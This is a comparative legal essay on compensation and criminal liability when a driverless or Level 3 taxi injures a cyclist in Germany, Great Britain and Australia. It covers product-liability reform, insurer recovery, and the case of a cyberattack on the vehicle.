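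The old Product Liability Act of 1989 makes a producer pay for injuries from a defective product without proof of negligence. It was written for physical objects, and lawyers have argued for decades over whether software alone is a product. The dispute matters less for a taxi, because the car as a whole is certainly a product, software included, and the carmaker is liable for a defect in the driving system even if another firm wrote it. The software firm's own liability is less certain. Liability for a fault introduced by an update is also less certain, because under the old Act a producer is not liable for defects that arose after it put the product on the market. If the Act does not apply, the insurer would have to prove negligence.

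The new Act implements EU Directive 2024/2853. The government's bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), came up for its final vote on 8 October, according to Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. The Bundestag adopted it, and the Act applies from 9 December 2026, as Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reported. It changes the insurer's position in several ways:

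- Software is a product however the maker delivers it, so the insurer can sue the software firm directly.
- A manufacturer that can still change a product through updates is also responsible for defects that come from an update, or from the lack of one.
- Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. Under the Directive, they presume a defect if a company refuses, or if the product breaches safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury.
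- The old ceiling of 85 million euros for injuries from the same defect disappears. DIHK's *Product liability extended*, from the German chambers of commerce, lists this among the main changes and expects more litigation.

The third change matters most for driving systems because an outsider can hardly show which part of a neural network failed to recognise a cyclist. If proving the case is excessively difficult for technical reasons, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption, and it can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control.

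The new Act will not cover most taxis for years. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Germany: Update on product liability law* (2026), the old Act continues to apply to products marketed up to 8 December 2026. Two identical taxis in one fleet could fall under different rules if the company bought one in November and the other in January. A large software update might bring the older taxi under the new rules, since the Directive's preamble treats a substantially modified product as newly placed on the market. Courts will have to decide how large the update must be.

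### Great Britain: the insurer pays

In Great Britain, the cyclist claims under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, which covers vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely. Taxis in the 2026 pilot scheme must be on this list. Under section 2, if a listed and insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer is liable for the damage.

She does not have to show that the taxi drove badly, whereas with a human driver she would have to prove negligence. She must still show that the taxi caused the accident, at least in part, and the Act does not define "caused". If the taxi had stopped correctly at the kerb and she had ridden into the back of it, a court would have to decide whether the taxi was even a partial cause.

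The insurer's liability is unlimited for injuries, but for property damage it is capped at the ordinary limit for compulsory motor insurance, currently £1.2 million per accident. If the cyclist was partly to blame, a court reduces her compensation as it would in any other road case, treating the taxi's behaviour as if it were the insurer's own fault.

If nobody insured the taxi, the owner is liable only if it is a public body exempt from compulsory insurance or the vehicle is in the service of the Crown. The Act does not specify who pays if a private company let its policy lapse. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, who has to insure a driverless vehicle under the 2024 Act will depend on its ownership and on the operator's licence conditions. The government should specify who has to insure the vehicle in every licence, because two companies could each rely on the other to do it and leave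 the taxi without cover.

The cyclist would be worse off if one of the supervised taxis now operating in London injured her. The person in the driving seat is legally the driver, so the 2018 Act does not apply and the cyclist has to prove negligence. If the software swerved so suddenly that no careful driver could have corrected it, the driver was not negligent. She would then have to sue the companies behind the vehicle and face the difficulties of proof that the 2018 Act was meant to remove. In Germany the keeper would pay in either case.

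### Great Britain: altered software and missed updates

Insurers may limit their liability under section 2 by contract only in two situations that involve software. Both depend on what the insured person did or knew.

The first is a software alteration that the policy prohibits and that the insured person made or knew about. The second is a failure to install an update that the insured person knew or ought to have known was safety-critical. An update is safety-critical if using the vehicle without it would be unsafe.

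These exceptions do not reduce what the cyclist receives. Suppose the carmaker had sent out an update to fix the taxi's recognition of bicycles, and the taxi company had postponed it for two weeks to keep its cars earning. The insurer would still pay her in full, and could then recover the money from the taxi company to the extent the policy provides for that. But the exceptions can limit what insured people receive for their own injuries. The owner of a self-driving car who ignored such an update could receive no compensation for their own broken leg.

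A person in charge of a car may negligently let it start driving itself when that is not appropriate, for example in thick fog when the system was built for clear weather. If the accident is wholly due to this negligence, that person cannot claim from the insurer for their own injuries, but a cyclist hit by the car still can.

### Great Britain: recovery under a law from 1987

Section 5 of the 2018 Act lets the insurer recover from anyone else who is liable to the cyclist. It can sue once a judgment, an arbitration award or an enforceable agreement fixes the amount it owes her, and it has two years from then to do so. If the insurer recovers more than it paid her, not counting interest, it must give her the difference.

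Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* describes the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 as the basis of insurance for automated driving. An injured cyclist is paid quickly because the insurer takes on any dispute about the software. But section 5 creates no new liability for manufacturers. To recover the money from a carmaker or software firm, the insurer has to show that the company would have been liable to the cyclist in negligence or under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Part 1 of the 2018 Act also gives the insurer no right to the vehicle's data.

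Like the old German Act, the 1987 Act imposes liability without fault, but lawmakers wrote it with physical products in mind. A producer can defend itself by showing that the defect did not exist when it supplied the car, a defence poorly suited to a driving system that changes every month. According to the Law Commission's *Product liability*, the few reported cases suggest that claimants struggle to prove a defect and its consequences in complex technical cases.

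The Law Commission opened a consultation on reform on 8 October 2026. Its provisional proposals would treat software and AI systems as products, and downloads as a form of supply. They include a rebuttable presumption of defect in cases with exceptional evidential difficulties, and clearer rules for substantially modified products. The existing defences would remain, adapted to digital products. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027. Parliament would then have to pass a law, so the driverless services planned for late 2027 will start under the 1987 rules.

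Until then, insurers carry the risk that nobody can prove what went wrong. They will presumably charge taxi companies for that risk, or require the carmaker to agree by contract to share its data and bear part of the cost. The delay therefore costs the cyclist little, but it may be very expensive for a small operator, particularly if no insurer has enough experience of its driving system to price the risk.

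### Australia: it depends on the state

Each Australian state and territory has its own compulsory injury insurance scheme, and the rules of that scheme determine who pays an injured cyclist. The schemes cover only injuries to people, so the cyclist has to claim separately for damage to the bicycle.

Victoria's scheme pays for treatment and lost income regardless of who was at fault. The Australian Capital Territory's scheme pays fixed benefits for up to five years without requiring proof of fault, and people with more serious injuries can claim further compensation if they prove that someone else was at fault. In Queensland, injured people can ordinarily claim compensation only if somebody was at fault, but a separate scheme provides care after catastrophic injuries. Australia has no national limit comparable to the German one, because each scheme sets its own benefits.

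The National Transport Commission's *Motor accident injury insurance and automated vehicles* (2019) explains why driverless taxis do not fit these schemes well. An automated driving system cannot be negligent, so the cyclist in Brisbane may be unable to prove that anyone was at fault. The schemes are also generally designed to cover human error, not faulty products. Even where fault is not required, an injury may qualify only if "the driving of" a vehicle caused it, and the state laws were not written with a machine driver in mind. This affects Melbourne and Canberra as well, though a court there might readily decide that a moving taxi was being driven.

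The Commission consulted on six options, including a new scheme for automated vehicles only and a single policy covering all of a vehicle's liabilities. It received 25 submissions, and almost all respondents supported expanding the existing schemes, because injured people would then get help quickly and automated vehicles would be only a small part of the fleet for some time. The Insurance Commission of Western Australia wanted the discussion to focus on keeping the cost with whoever caused the injury. Without a way to recover the money, ordinary motorists' premiums would in effect subsidise software companies.

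In August 2019 transport ministers agreed that the schemes should cover injuries caused while a driving system is engaged, on the condition that each state and territory first reviews how its insurers can recover the money from the party at fault. Ministers also adopted eight principles. Under the first, nobody should be better or worse off than if a human driver had injured them.

That principle is fair, but applying it in Brisbane would mean pretending that a human had driven the taxi and deciding whether that person was negligent. It would be simpler to treat the driving system's breach of a traffic rule as fault, but the ministers left such details to the states.

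### What the states have enacted since 2019

The 2019 plan scheduled the new state laws for late 2021, but the National Transport Commission's web page on the reform, *Motor accident injury insurance and automated vehicles*, still lists the central steps as work to be done. Transport ministers do not control the insurance schemes, so they asked the ministers who do, through the Board of Treasurers, to endorse the decision. Treasury officials are considering the options. Changes are needed to insurers' recovery rights, access to the schemes and access to crash data, and the Commission names no state that has made them.

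Automated taxis may therefore start operating before the insurance is in place. Ministers want limited deployment from 2027, and people injured in a crash should not have to test in court a law known to be inadequate since 2019. States could solve the problem for early services by requiring each operator to buy insurance that pays injured people on the same terms as the state scheme.

The planned federal law would give insurers the Automated Driving System Entity to sue. Australian product liability law is also more modern than British law in one respect, because the Australian Consumer Law has expressly counted computer software as goods since 2011. A manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a safety defect, even without proof of carelessness. However, it can argue that the defect did not exist when it supplied the goods, which again makes claims over faulty updates difficult. Whether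 a state insurer can use such a claim depends on the state's own recovery rules, so the ministers wanted those rules reviewed first.

### Punishing a person

Companies pay the compensation in all three countries, but criminal law has mostly dealt with drivers. If an automated taxi hits a cyclist, the passenger in the back faces no punishment in any of them, because she was not driving. It is harder to say who is punished if a Level 3 car hits the cyclist while its owner is at the wheel reading emails.

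In Germany the owner is still the driver. If the car drove into the cyclist on a clear day without warning, the owner has probably committed no offence. If the owner kept reading although it was obviously snowing and the system was built only for dry weather, that could be negligent bodily injury, punishable under the Criminal Code by up to three years in prison or a fine. The owner would also be personally liable for compensation unless they could show they were not at fault.

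The evidence will often concern the few seconds before the crash. A prosecutor would have to show how much snow had fallen, what the owner could have seen while typing, and that a person who reacted at once could still have prevented the collision. If such a person could not have prevented it, the owner's inattention did not cause the injury.

The immunity in the 2024 Act will put the British user-in-charge in a better position. They will not have to notice that the weather has changed, because the car must recognise its own limits. The immunity has no practical effect until the first authorisation.

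The immunity ends when the time allowed for taking over runs out, so the user-in-charge is responsible if the car hits the cyclist a moment later. It does not cover a driver's other duties, so a user-in-charge who is drunk, has no insurance or lets a child travel without a seat belt can still be prosecuted. The Law Commissions had also recommended withholding immunity from anyone who deliberately alters the system to work where its designers did not intend.

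The changes Australian ministers have agreed for Level 3 cars are closer to the British approach than the German one, because the company would be responsible for how the system drives.

The British and Australian rules seem fairer, because it makes little sense to tell people they may stop watching the road and then prosecute them for something they missed as a result. A German lawyer could reply that the owner has to react only to obvious circumstances, and that an owner who does nothing in a snowstorm has done something wrong. This is convincing for a snowstorm but less so for light drizzle, where the owner has to guess what a court will later call obvious.

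### Punishing a company

After a crash involving a driverless taxi, German prosecutors would look for an individual who made a mistake. This could be a technical supervisor who approved a manoeuvre although the camera showed the cyclist, a mechanic who signed off a misaligned sensor, or a manager who ignored reports of near misses. Each would be criminally liable only if their own negligence caused the injury. German law has no criminal liability for companies, but if a manager commits a negligent offence in the company's business, the authorities can fine the company up to five million euros, or more if it gained a larger amount from the offence.

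Prosecuting individuals works badly when many people each made a small mistake. One engineer may have chosen the training data, another may have set a threshold and a third may have approved the release, all according to the company's rules. A court might not convict any of them. The authorities can still revoke the operating permit, which protects other road users and probably costs the company more than a fine would.

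The British Act, once in force, will let the regulator penalise the company for the traffic infraction itself, without having to show that an individual was at fault. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which obliges companies to protect the public from the risks of their work, could in principle also lead to a prosecution and an unlimited fine. Corporate manslaughter would not apply because the cyclist survived.

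Australia's planned general safety duty would shift punishment from the driver to the company. A breach would be easy to prove if the company had known for weeks that its taxis overlooked cyclists on their left and kept operating them. An unforeseeable mistake by the driving system might not be a breach, but the injured cyclist would still need compensation, so the injury schemes must not depend on whether the regulator wins its case.

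After a driverless taxi causes a crash, an order that forces the company to repair its whole fleet prevents more injuries than a prison sentence, because prison does not correct the software. This depends on the regulator having enough staff to check the repair. Some people will still find it unjust that a human driver could go to prison for turning carelessly across a cyclist's path while a company pays a penalty for the same manoeuvre.

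### If an attacker caused the crash

Suppose that the carmaker's brakes, the software and the company's maintenance were all in order, but an attacker made the taxi turn into the cyclist. None of the three countries has a compensation rule written for this case, and who pays depends largely on how the attack worked.

In **Germany**, the Road Traffic Act does not settle whether the attack counts as force majeure. The taxi company could argue that it does, because the attack came from outside and the company may have done everything it could to prevent it. But UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to prepare for a long list of attacks, so it is hard to call a common one unforeseeable. A court would probably reject the defence if the attacker had exploited a known flaw, and might accept it if no expert had thought the attack possible.

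The company has another argument if the attacker steered the taxi remotely. Under section 7(3), someone who uses a vehicle without the keeper's knowledge and consent is liable in the keeper's place. The legislature had car thieves in mind. The keeper remains liable as well if its own fault made the use possible, for example because it left the key in the ignition. Letting control room staff share one password would be comparable. The keeper cannot rely on the rule if it hired the attacker to operate the taxis. It is unclear whether a person at a laptop "uses" a vehicle in this sense, and even less clear if the person only fed its sensors false data.

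If only the attacker is liable, the motor insurer can refuse to pay, because it does not cover damage that the liable person caused deliberately. The cyclist could then claim from the German compensation fund for traffic victims, which exists partly for such cases, though she may have to exhaust other claims first.

In **Great Britain**, liability under the 2018 Act depends on the type of attack, because the insurer is liable only if the taxi was "driving itself". Section 8 defines this as operating in a mode in which no individual is controlling the vehicle or needs to monitor it. If the attacker sent false positioning signals and the driving system reacted to them, the taxi was still driving itself and the insurer must pay.

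If the attacker steered the taxi, an individual was controlling it, so on a literal reading section 2 does not apply. The cyclist's lawyer would answer that the definition refers to the vehicle's operating mode, and that the taxi was in its self-driving mode while the attacker merely interfered with it. This reading fits the purpose of the Act, because a victim cannot know whether an outsider was steering. The insurer would reply that Parliament could have included vehicles under an intruder's control and did not.

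If the insurer won that argument, she would have to rely on ordinary motor insurance. British insurers must normally pay judgments against people who drove an insured vehicle without permission, such as thieves. She could use this route only if the attacker were identified and she obtained a judgment against them. Her last resort would be the Motor Insurers' Bureau, the industry's fund for victims of uninsured and untraced drivers, but its rules were also written for people in cars.

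The software exceptions in section 4 do not let the insurer avoid paying her, because they cover alterations only if an insured person made or knew about them. If the taxi company had ignored a safety-critical update that would have kept the attacker out, the insurer would still have to pay her but could then recover the money from the company.

In **Australia**, the National Transport Commission recognised in 2019 that driving systems may be susceptible to "external interference". The ministers' decision covers injuries caused while the driving system is engaged but, like the British definition, leaves open what happens when an attacker has overridden the system. The states have yet to write the detailed rules, so they can still expressly include hacked vehicles. In Melbourne the scheme would probably pay anyway if it accepts that the injury resulted from driving. In Brisbane the attacker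 is at fault, but it is unclear whether the taxi's compulsory policy covers the attacker's fault.

| What the attacker did | Germany | Great Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed the driving system false data | Taxi company through its insurer, unless a court accepts force majeure | Taxi's insurer | State scheme, with the same doubts as for any driverless taxi |
| Steered the taxi from outside | **Unclear.** Taxi company if its fault let the attacker in, otherwise perhaps only the attacker and then the compensation fund | **Unclear.** Taxi's insurer if the self-driving mode is what counts, otherwise ordinary motor cover or the Bureau | **Unclear.** Depends on the state and on whether the driving system still counts as engaged |
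| Used their own access as a control room employee | Taxi company through its insurer, though the insurer could contest cover for a deliberate act | Taxi's insurer if the system was still driving, **unclear** if the employee steered | **Unclear** in fault-based states |

The attacker is liable in all three countries but may be unknown, abroad or penniless, so whoever pays for the damage will try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Under the new EU rules, courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product was defective. The manufacturer cannot reduce its liability to the cyclist on the ground that a third party helped to cause the damage. If the taxi's modem accepted unsigned messages, the carmaker would therefore owe her the full amount and would itself have to pursue the attacker.

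British and Australian claimants would have to argue that the public is entitled to expect a car to resist such an attack. That should be easy if the carmaker ignored a published flaw. It will be much harder if the attack was new to everyone, so the loss will probably stay with the taxi's insurer or the injury scheme. This is tolerable if attacks are rare and affect single cars, but an attack on a whole fleet could injure hundreds of people in an hour. The German cap of ten million euros applies to each damaging event, so compensation could depend heavily on whether a court counted such an attack as one event or as hundreds.

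Criminal law has fewer gaps, because causing injury through a computer is an offence in all three countries. In Germany, dangerous interference with road traffic carries at least one year in prison if the attacker meant to cause an accident. In Britain, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 allows a life sentence for an unauthorised act on a computer that causes serious injury, if the attacker intended that harm or was reckless about it.
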